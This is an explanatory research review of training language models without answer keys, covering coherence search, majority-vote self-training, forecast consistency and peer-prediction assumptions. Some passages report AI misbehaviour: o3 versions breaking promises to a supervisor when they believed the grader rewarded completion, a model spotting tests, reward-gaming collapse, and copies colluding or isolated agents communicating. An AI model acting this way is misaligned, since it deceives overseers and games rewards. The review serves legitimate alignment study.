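Researchers test consistency training much as they test scoring methods with paid participants. They train a model without the answer key, then use the key to check what it learned.

Early results were mixed. The probe that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 did better than asking the model directly on a collection of ten datasets, but Farquhar and colleagues later found that it sometimes tracked a character's opinion instead of the truth. In 2023, Burns and other researchers tried consistency methods while studying how to train strong models with weak supervision. According to AISI, these methods often gave reward models no useful signal.

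### Nearly as good as the answer key

Wen and colleagues got much stronger results in 2025 with internal coherence maximisation, the search for labels that predict one another without contradictions. They used pretrained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks:

- judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct (GSM8K)
- judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)
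- choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a user (Alpaca)
- guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote

For each of the first three tasks, the search labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these labels and tested it on new examples.

| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
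| Internal coherence maximisation | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Training on GPT-4o's labels | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| Training on one person's label per example | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| The 2022 probe | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | – |

The search came within about a point of training on correct answers. When asked directly, the same models scored only 48% on GSM8K and 60% on TruthfulQA. On the blog posts, the trained model also did much better than five human annotators, who were right about 60% of the time. On Alpaca, the "correct" reply is the one that most of four people preferred. The search predicted that consensus better than single annotators' labels did, but this doesn't show that it is better than people at judging what is helpful.

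The researchers at first suspected that correct labels had leaked into the training. They removed the labels from the files, ran the search again, and had a co-author replicate the findings with a different model. They could not rule out that the public test questions were in Llama's pretraining data, but this is less worrying because Llama answered them poorly when asked directly.

In another test, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as the search's labels. The search's labels still worked better. The researchers suspect that the search's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. If so, the remaining errors in those labels are probably systematic, which would make them harder to notice on a task without an answer key.

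Starting the search from wrong labels instead of random ones lowered accuracy only moderately, because the search can revise early labels. A model that starts out misaligned would be a harder test, and AISI says it is still an open question whether the method could correct one. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA. On the made-up preference for poems about the sun, the full search did no better than guessing.

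### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. For the reward model, they first had the pretrained Claude label 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. These conversations were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers split them into groups, fine-tuned a model on the labels of all but one group, used it to relabel the remaining group, and repeated this.

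They compared the result with a reward model trained on the same pairs with high-quality human labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the one trained on human labels did better on average. When they used a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one trained on human labels did slightly worse.

They then trained one assistant with each of the two Sonnet reward models. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, the two areas where correctness is easiest to check. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, so they measure what another Anthropic model rewards, which may differ from what users would find correct or helpful.

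People still wrote the description "helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues say that people would need to check whether the model interprets such descriptions as intended.

### Three ways to make the task harder

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the usual test sets are too easy. In those sets, no feature is more prominent than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

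They tested the 2022 probe and a similar one based on the direction in which the activations for "true" and "false" differ most. They also tested a substitute for internal coherence maximisation that takes less compute. The model labels some examples, is shown its own labels in the next prompt, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found these labels about as accurate as those from the full search. Finally, they tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on correct labels for simple statements about which number is larger and then applies it to the difficult task.

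**A feature more prominent than truth.** The model saw a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem and had to pick the right one. In one version, the researchers added to the prompt a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In a second, they added punctuation to one solution, and in a third, they rewrote one in a different tense. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with the professor's answer, less than 5 with the added punctuation, and less than 2 with the changed tense.

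They also used real political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except a group of combined probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the comments' toxicity at least about as well as their explicitness.

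**Few or no false examples.** A developer who wants to detect malicious code will mostly have harmless code to train on. The researchers collected sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing its assigned task or secretly installing dummy malware. They made training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

Each method's score was how often it rated a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one, so guessing would score 50%. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 75%. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use these examples, scored 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

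On GSM8K, both kinds of unsupervised probe worked as well as usual, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. The researchers had expected the imbalance to cause problems in both cases.

**Questions without an answer.** The third dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat bearing arms as a fundamental right. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the values. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics. This share would be close to 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that scored both kinds of claim the same way. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

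Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained a single probe on both the consistency objective and the labelled easy statements, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features. Second, they combined 128 or 256 different probes, hoping at least one would follow the truth. Before combining the probes, they reversed the answers of any probe that disagreed with the others on more than half the examples. A mixed version gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy statements. Combining probes helped with some distractions, including political leaning, but no version worked reliably on all three challenges.

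These results do not directly contradict those of Wen and colleagues, because the stress tests did not include the full search or any fine-tuning. But they show that a good score on GSM8K is little evidence of how the method will perform on a task with a more prominent feature. If the method failed on a real task with no answer key, the developer might never find out.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

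A simpler approach applies output agreement to a single model, rewarding it whenever it gives its own most common answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Solutions with the most common final answer received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely.

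The correct answer to the problem about the secretary's letters in the previous section was 704. If 14 of the 32 solutions give 128 and 12 give 704, the 14 wrong solutions receive the reward, so 128 becomes more common next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Training therefore helps at first if the most common answer is usually right.

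Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for giving answers that agreed with each other. Training this way on any of three problem sets roughly doubled its accuracy on new competition problems. With two of the sets, its best accuracy matched that of training on correct answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of the level reached by training on correct answers, and then collapsed. The model now wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, because identical answers always agree. Many groups in the candy game had also ended up making the same claim every time.

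Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse:

- They could stop training at the peak, which they located with correct answers to just 1% of the problems.
- They could take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. Training was then stable and worked about as well.
- They could train on only the easiest third of the problems. The size of the majority identifies these without an answer key.
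- They could train on very few problems. With 30, the model settled on one answer to each problem, and its accuracy stayed high.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compared rewards based on majority voting with rewards for the model's own confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing of the fall depended more on the starting model than on design choices. Small datasets prevented this collapse, even when all the majority answers were wrong at first.

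Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that the starting model mattered most, in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. Majority voting helped only a model that had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text. A general model learning science improved briefly, then collapsed after 500 steps. Models rewarded for confidence collapsed in every case.

A Llama model that had failed did improve with majority voting after it was fine-tuned on detailed reasoning that led to correct answers. It improved more if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. The process still used correct answers, but at a stage before the majority voting.

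Rahman, Shen and colleagues also trained models on fixed answer keys after replacing some correct answers with the model's most common wrong ones. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, so wrong labels alone do not explain the collapse. With majority voting, the labels change along with the model, so an error can grow. Training on fixed majority answers succeeded in the other study, which supports this explanation.

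Researchers have not settled when the method is safe to use, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). That paper examines whether the errors across a batch of problems have something in common, rather than whether each vote is right. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) predicts before training which problems are still undecided between the leading answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that collecting correct labels for selected problems, often ones where the majority was wrong, substantially reduced collapse.

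A method can also seek agreement among a model's answers to different questions. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter Llama repeatedly answer 100 GSM8K problems while showing it its own answers to other problems. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. Some early runs collapsed, so the researchers generated half of the new answers with the original prompt. The model's developer reports 44% on GSM8K with a different test procedure, so the method may mostly have recovered an ability the model already had.

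### Checking forecasts for contradictions

Forecasts about the distant future can't be compared with outcomes yet, but a developer can check them for contradictions today. Paleka and colleagues tested whether such checks reveal which forecaster to trust. They treated a model's probabilities as prices set by an automated market maker. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)] dollars if it does not, where a negative amount is a loss. They measured the size of a contradiction as the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee.

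In the earlier example, with forecasts of 0.5 for Trump and 0.7 for someone else, the bettor can guarantee 4.3 cents. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would guarantee the bettor about one cent, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 10 points away from adding up to 1, but would guarantee 5.7 cents because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1.

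The researchers ran ten kinds of consistency check on eight language models, most of which answered 5,000 sets of related questions. They then compared the results with the models' accuracy in forecasting events that had already happened by the time of the study. Models that contradicted themselves less were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Other checks were of little use for predicting accuracy.

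These correlations compare different forecasters, so they may mostly show that more capable models are better at both logic and forecasting. They do not show that a model's coherent forecasts are more likely to be right than its incoherent ones. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, which will test whether the pattern holds over a longer period.

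The researchers built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until no bettor could profit from contradictions between them. The forecaster more often passed the kinds of consistency check used for the adjustment, but it did not predict events more accurately.

One reason may be that a contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. In the Trump example, lowering both forecasts by 0.1 reduces their combined quadratic penalty, but if Trump wins, the penalty on the forecast of his victory rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

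## Assumptions that change when a trained model replaces a paid person

The theorems on scoring answers without knowing the truth assume that respondents want money, know things that others do not, and cannot easily agree on their answers in advance. A language model in training may meet none of these assumptions. Some differences weaken the theorems' guarantees, while others let a developer do things that are impossible with human respondents.

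### Choosing an answer and being trained to give it

All the scoring methods assume that higher-scoring answers will become more common. Training changes a model through a long series of small adjustments, and an equilibrium theorem does not show where those adjustments will lead.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied this question for Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. Alice and Bob answer a long series of similar yes-or-no questions. In each round, Alice gains a point if she agrees with Bob and loses one if her answer matches his answer to the previous question. Bob is scored the same way. Each can report honestly, reverse every answer, always say "yes" or always say "no", and shifts towards whichever strategy would have earned the most so far.

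If Alice always says "yes", her total never exceeds 1, because she gains a point whenever Bob says "yes" but loses it in the next round. Honesty keeps earning her points as long as Bob is mostly honest too, which makes both more likely to be honest later. Feng and colleagues proved that the two eventually settle either on honesty or on reversing every answer. The proof requires the learners to stop experimenting quickly enough once one option is clearly ahead, a condition the researchers added after Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the original theorem.

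Other sensible learners may never learn to answer honestly. Many learning algorithms guarantee only "no regret", meaning that in the long run no single option would have earned noticeably more than the learner did. Feng and colleagues proved that under any scheme of this kind, two such learners can end up following a fixed sequence of answers unrelated to their signals. Language models are also a harder case than Alice, who has four options and finds out what each would have earned, because a model can answer in countless ways and training usually scores only the answers it produces.

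Training also makes features more common when they merely accompany high scores. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the change in a feature's frequency equals the covariance between the feature and the factor by which an update multiplies each answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers have a feature, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the rest by 0.8. The feature's share rises from 50% to 60%, even if the reward never depended on it.

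In one experiment, a small model answered multiple-choice sums, each with a hint from the user, and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. A person who was bad at sums might have done the same. Under peer scoring, though, any habit that goes with agreement could spread this way, including a shared misconception.

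Some models appear to work out what will score well, as a paid person would. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets had to contrast the grader with the leadership, because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

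*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without it. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

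The experiment does not show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, since pleasing a grader can also serve some other goal. But a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader is more like the respondents in the theorems than one that has only acquired habits. This helps if honest answers get the most reward and the model believes they do. Such a model might also look for an uninformative equilibrium, or stop being honest when it thinks nobody is scoring.

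### Models that make the same mistakes

Self-resolving markets, Liu and Chen's surrogate scores, and the score that Chen and colleagues used on panels of model judges all require respondents' errors to be independent given the truth. Language models are unlikely to meet this condition because they were trained on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a comparison of 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and size.

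Newer models show the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The correlation here was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. In the same study, adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models shared few errors. That gives the designer more independent evidence, though the eleven models' majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest alone.

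Sometimes the best answer comes from a minority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Forecasts may be affected too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions, and cites 0.1–0.3 as typical for people. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with people may therefore exaggerate the difference.

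This example uses invented numbers to show how shared errors affect a peer score. Models answer many yes-or-no questions under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. Every model has learned the same wrong answer to one question in five and the right answer to the rest. A model that repeats what it has learned always agrees with its peer on the same question and half the time on different ones, so its average score is 0.5.

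Suppose one model corrects the mistakes. It scores −0.5 on every question it corrects, so its average falls to 0.3. Training on these scores would lead it to make the mistakes again.

A developer can look for models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much one model's text helps a program compress another's. They compared 38 models on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs with the least similar texts by this measure had about half the chance-corrected rate of shared wrong answers of the most similar pairs, though their rate was still above zero.

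### A shared prior without separate signals

The 2005 peer-prediction method, Bayesian truth serum and self-resolving markets also need respondents to have a common prior, which people rarely have. Copies of a single model with the same prompt do have one, but they may have no separate evidence.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A copy that answers "no" has no more reason to expect "no" from a peer than a copy that answers "yes", because both answers are random draws from the same probabilities. The 2005 method therefore lacks the difference in expectations it relies on. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) states that if an agent's signal is unrelated to the answer that determines its score, giving the same answer every time does at least as well as answering honestly.

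Scoring copies of the model across many questions still gives different answers different scores, because the model's most common answer varies by question. If 70% of copies answer "yes" to a question, and "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme gives "yes" an expected score of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 on that question and "no" a score of −0.2. The scheme therefore rewards the model's most common answer whether or not it is correct, as majority voting does.

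*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) provides some evidence that repeated runs of one model do not behave like people with different knowledge. A person who lacks a fact tends to get all the questions that depend on it wrong. Ali looked for such groups of errors in the model's independently drawn answers and found none. The groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples.

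Copies of a model fail together on hard questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested several models on the cooperative card game Hanabi by having three copies of each judge the same teammate. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and this difference alone predicted that all three copies would be wrong 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if their errors were independent. Copies of some models shared even more errors than difficulty predicted. Using different models instead of copies removed these extra shared errors, but not the ones due to difficulty.

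Panels of different models can therefore be better than repeated answers from one model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that such panels can be more accurate even when their members are individually no better. But different models may also have different priors, which the theorems handle less well. Qiu and colleagues' second theorem allows for different priors only when the pool of models is very large.

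### Coordination without communication

Methods that reward agreement need respondents who cannot easily coordinate. Anonymous strangers who answer once meet this condition fairly well, but copies of one model can reach the same convention separately because they reason the same way.

A group of respondents can profit without including everyone. In an example from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), 100 respondents each receive one of two signals, and the more common signal has a probability of 2/3. A respondent who receives the more common signal assigns a probability of 0.8 to a peer having received it too, while one who receives the rarer signal puts that probability at 0.4. The designer treats each answer as a forecast and scores it against the answers of all the others.

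If everyone is honest, the average score is 0.63. If 40 participants agree beforehand to give the more common answer whatever their signal, those 40 average 0.68. With these numbers, a group of 28 is enough to profit. A designer is unlikely to find 28 people working together among 100 hired strangers, but should perhaps expect 28 copies of the same model to do so.

When all the respondents are copies of the model in training, an update changes every copy at once, but an equilibrium theorem covers only the case where one respondent changes alone. Training can therefore move all the copies from honesty to a convention that gets a higher reward. Similarly, when Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with itself, it settled on a single answer. Qiu and colleagues avoided this risk by training on answers that other models had written beforehand.

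Models may also find ways to communicate. AISI points out that they could share code or written reasoning, which would let them make credible promises to one another. It adds that they may coordinate on different things than people do, which would make collusion harder to spot. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. AISI also considers it an open problem to define the kind of independence between models that such methods need.

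### Rewards that cost nothing

Strong incentives for people can be very expensive. A model's reward is only a number, so the developer can multiply it for free.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, show how powerful this could be in theory. In their model, each agent has a type, which covers what it wants, what it can do, what it knows and what it believes about the other agents. The agents report their types, and a rule chosen by the designer then tells each one what to do. If all of them do as they are told, an agent's reward is

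Λ × [2b(t) − Σb²] − u

and otherwise it is minus infinity. Here b is the set of probabilities that an agent of the reported type would assign to the others' types, b(t) is the one it would assign to what they actually reported, and Σb² is the sum of the squares of all these probabilities. The amount that an agent of the reported type would gain from the resulting actions is u, and Λ is a number that the designer chooses.

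The part in square brackets is a quadratic score, so an agent maximises its expected score by reporting the type whose beliefs it holds. Subtracting u cancels an honest agent's own preferences among the actions. If no two types have the same beliefs about the other agents, a lie lowers the expected score by at least some amount δ for each unit of Λ. An agent can gain at most a fixed amount M from the lie in other ways, so honesty is best once Λ reaches M/δ. The designer can therefore make any behaviour the agents are capable of into an equilibrium.

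For example, suppose the state of the world is equally likely to be 1 or 0. In state 1, both agents are type H. In state 0, one agent, chosen at random, is type L and the other is type H. The designer wants both agents to choose the action that matches the state, but each agent always prefers action 1.

An H agent thinks the other agent is also H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain that the other is H. Reporting H earns a score of 7/9 if the other agent reports H and 1/9 if it reports L. Reporting L earns 1 if the other reports H and −1 if it reports L. If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L, while an L agent expects 7/9 from reporting H and 1 from reporting L.

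| Agent's true type | Reports H | Reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 7/9 | 1 |

An agent of either type loses 2/9 of a point by lying. The designer knows that the state is 1 if both agents report H and 0 otherwise, so she can tell them which action to take. If an agent could gain 10 points from lying in some other way, Λ would have to be at least 45 to keep it honest. An employer might have to pay a lot of money for a Λ that large, while a developer would pay nothing.

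The theorem makes the strong assumption that the designer knows exactly what each type believes about the others. Suppose an H agent thinks the other is H with probability 0.9, but the designer uses 2/3. The agent then expects 0.71 for reporting H and 0.80 for reporting L, so it lies, and a larger Λ increases the gain from lying. Qiu and colleagues do not assume this knowledge, and use an expert model to estimate how one answer bears on another. But the expert's estimates can be wrong too, and multiplying the reward also multiplies the errors they introduce into it.

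Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. It does not rule out other equilibria, and it assumes that agents weigh rewards against whatever else they want. A model that has only acquired habits may not do this. Training also limits how large rewards can be in practice. Some common algorithms divide each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of answers, so multiplying every reward by 45 would change nothing.

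### Whether there is a belief to report

Theorems about honesty assume that a respondent has an answer in mind before she decides what to say. Qiu and colleagues call this the participant's personal answer and assume that the participant knows it. In their experiments, honesty was easy to define because the researchers had told some models to deceive. An ordinary model's personal answer is harder to define separately from the answer it gives.

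A model's first answer may reflect something other than a belief about the question. When Ali compared 24 models on multiple-choice questions, the strongest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This preference stayed with the letters when the order of the options changed, although most of it came from one small model.

A model also does not always act on what it says when asked. In Højmark and colleagues' early experiments, models could reliably repeat a claim from the invented documents but often ignored it when working on a task. If someone asks such a model whether the grader prefers a certain style of code, its reply and its code may suggest different beliefs.

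One response is to treat a belief as whatever best explains a model's behaviour across many situations. Bergemann and colleagues similarly suggest reading AI preferences as shorthand for coherent behaviour. A developer could then ask the same question with different wording, answer letters and apparent rewards, and check whether the answer stays the same. But a stable answer may just be a habit, and a model that behaves differently in different situations may have no single belief to find.

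Training can also change what a model believes. A person paid to repeat a popular mistake still knows it is a mistake. If training rewards a model for the same mistake, the correct answer may remain somewhere in its activations, or the mistake may replace it. If the mistake replaces it, the model would be honest by Qiu and colleagues' definition, because its report and its personal answer would match. Debate and training on verified answers avoid this problem by aiming for correct answers instead of sincere ones.

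### What is easier with models

Experimenters can ask a model the same question again with no memory of the first answer carrying over, which they cannot do with a person. Tieman and Markou, for example, put every benchmark question to each model five times in separate runs. Experimenters can also ask models far more questions than they could ask people. The 349 models in Kim and colleagues' larger comparison each answered over 12,000 questions, which is plenty for schemes that have to estimate how often respondents agree by chance.

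Models are also easier to isolate than people. A developer can start each model afresh for every question and hide the other answers from it. This stops the models from learning new conventions along the way, as the players in the candy game did, but it doesn't remove conventions they already share.

The most useful difference may be that a developer can control what each respondent knows. The developer could give each copy of a model one buyer's review of a product and nothing else. The copies would then share a prior but have different evidence, as the 2005 method requires. The developer could also ask each copy for a forecast before and after it reads its review, as Witkowski and Parkes's method does. Running the copies thousands of times could show how each kind of review changes their forecasts.

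The reviews would still have to be independent, and the copies might all misread them in the same way. For the mask mandate, a developer could give each copy different studies, but many of those studies might rely on the same infection data.

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they know, at almost no cost. As with people, this fails if the respondent can tell which questions are checks, and models sometimes can. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 noticed a conflict between what the user and the grader wanted, treated it as a test, and sided with the user. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.
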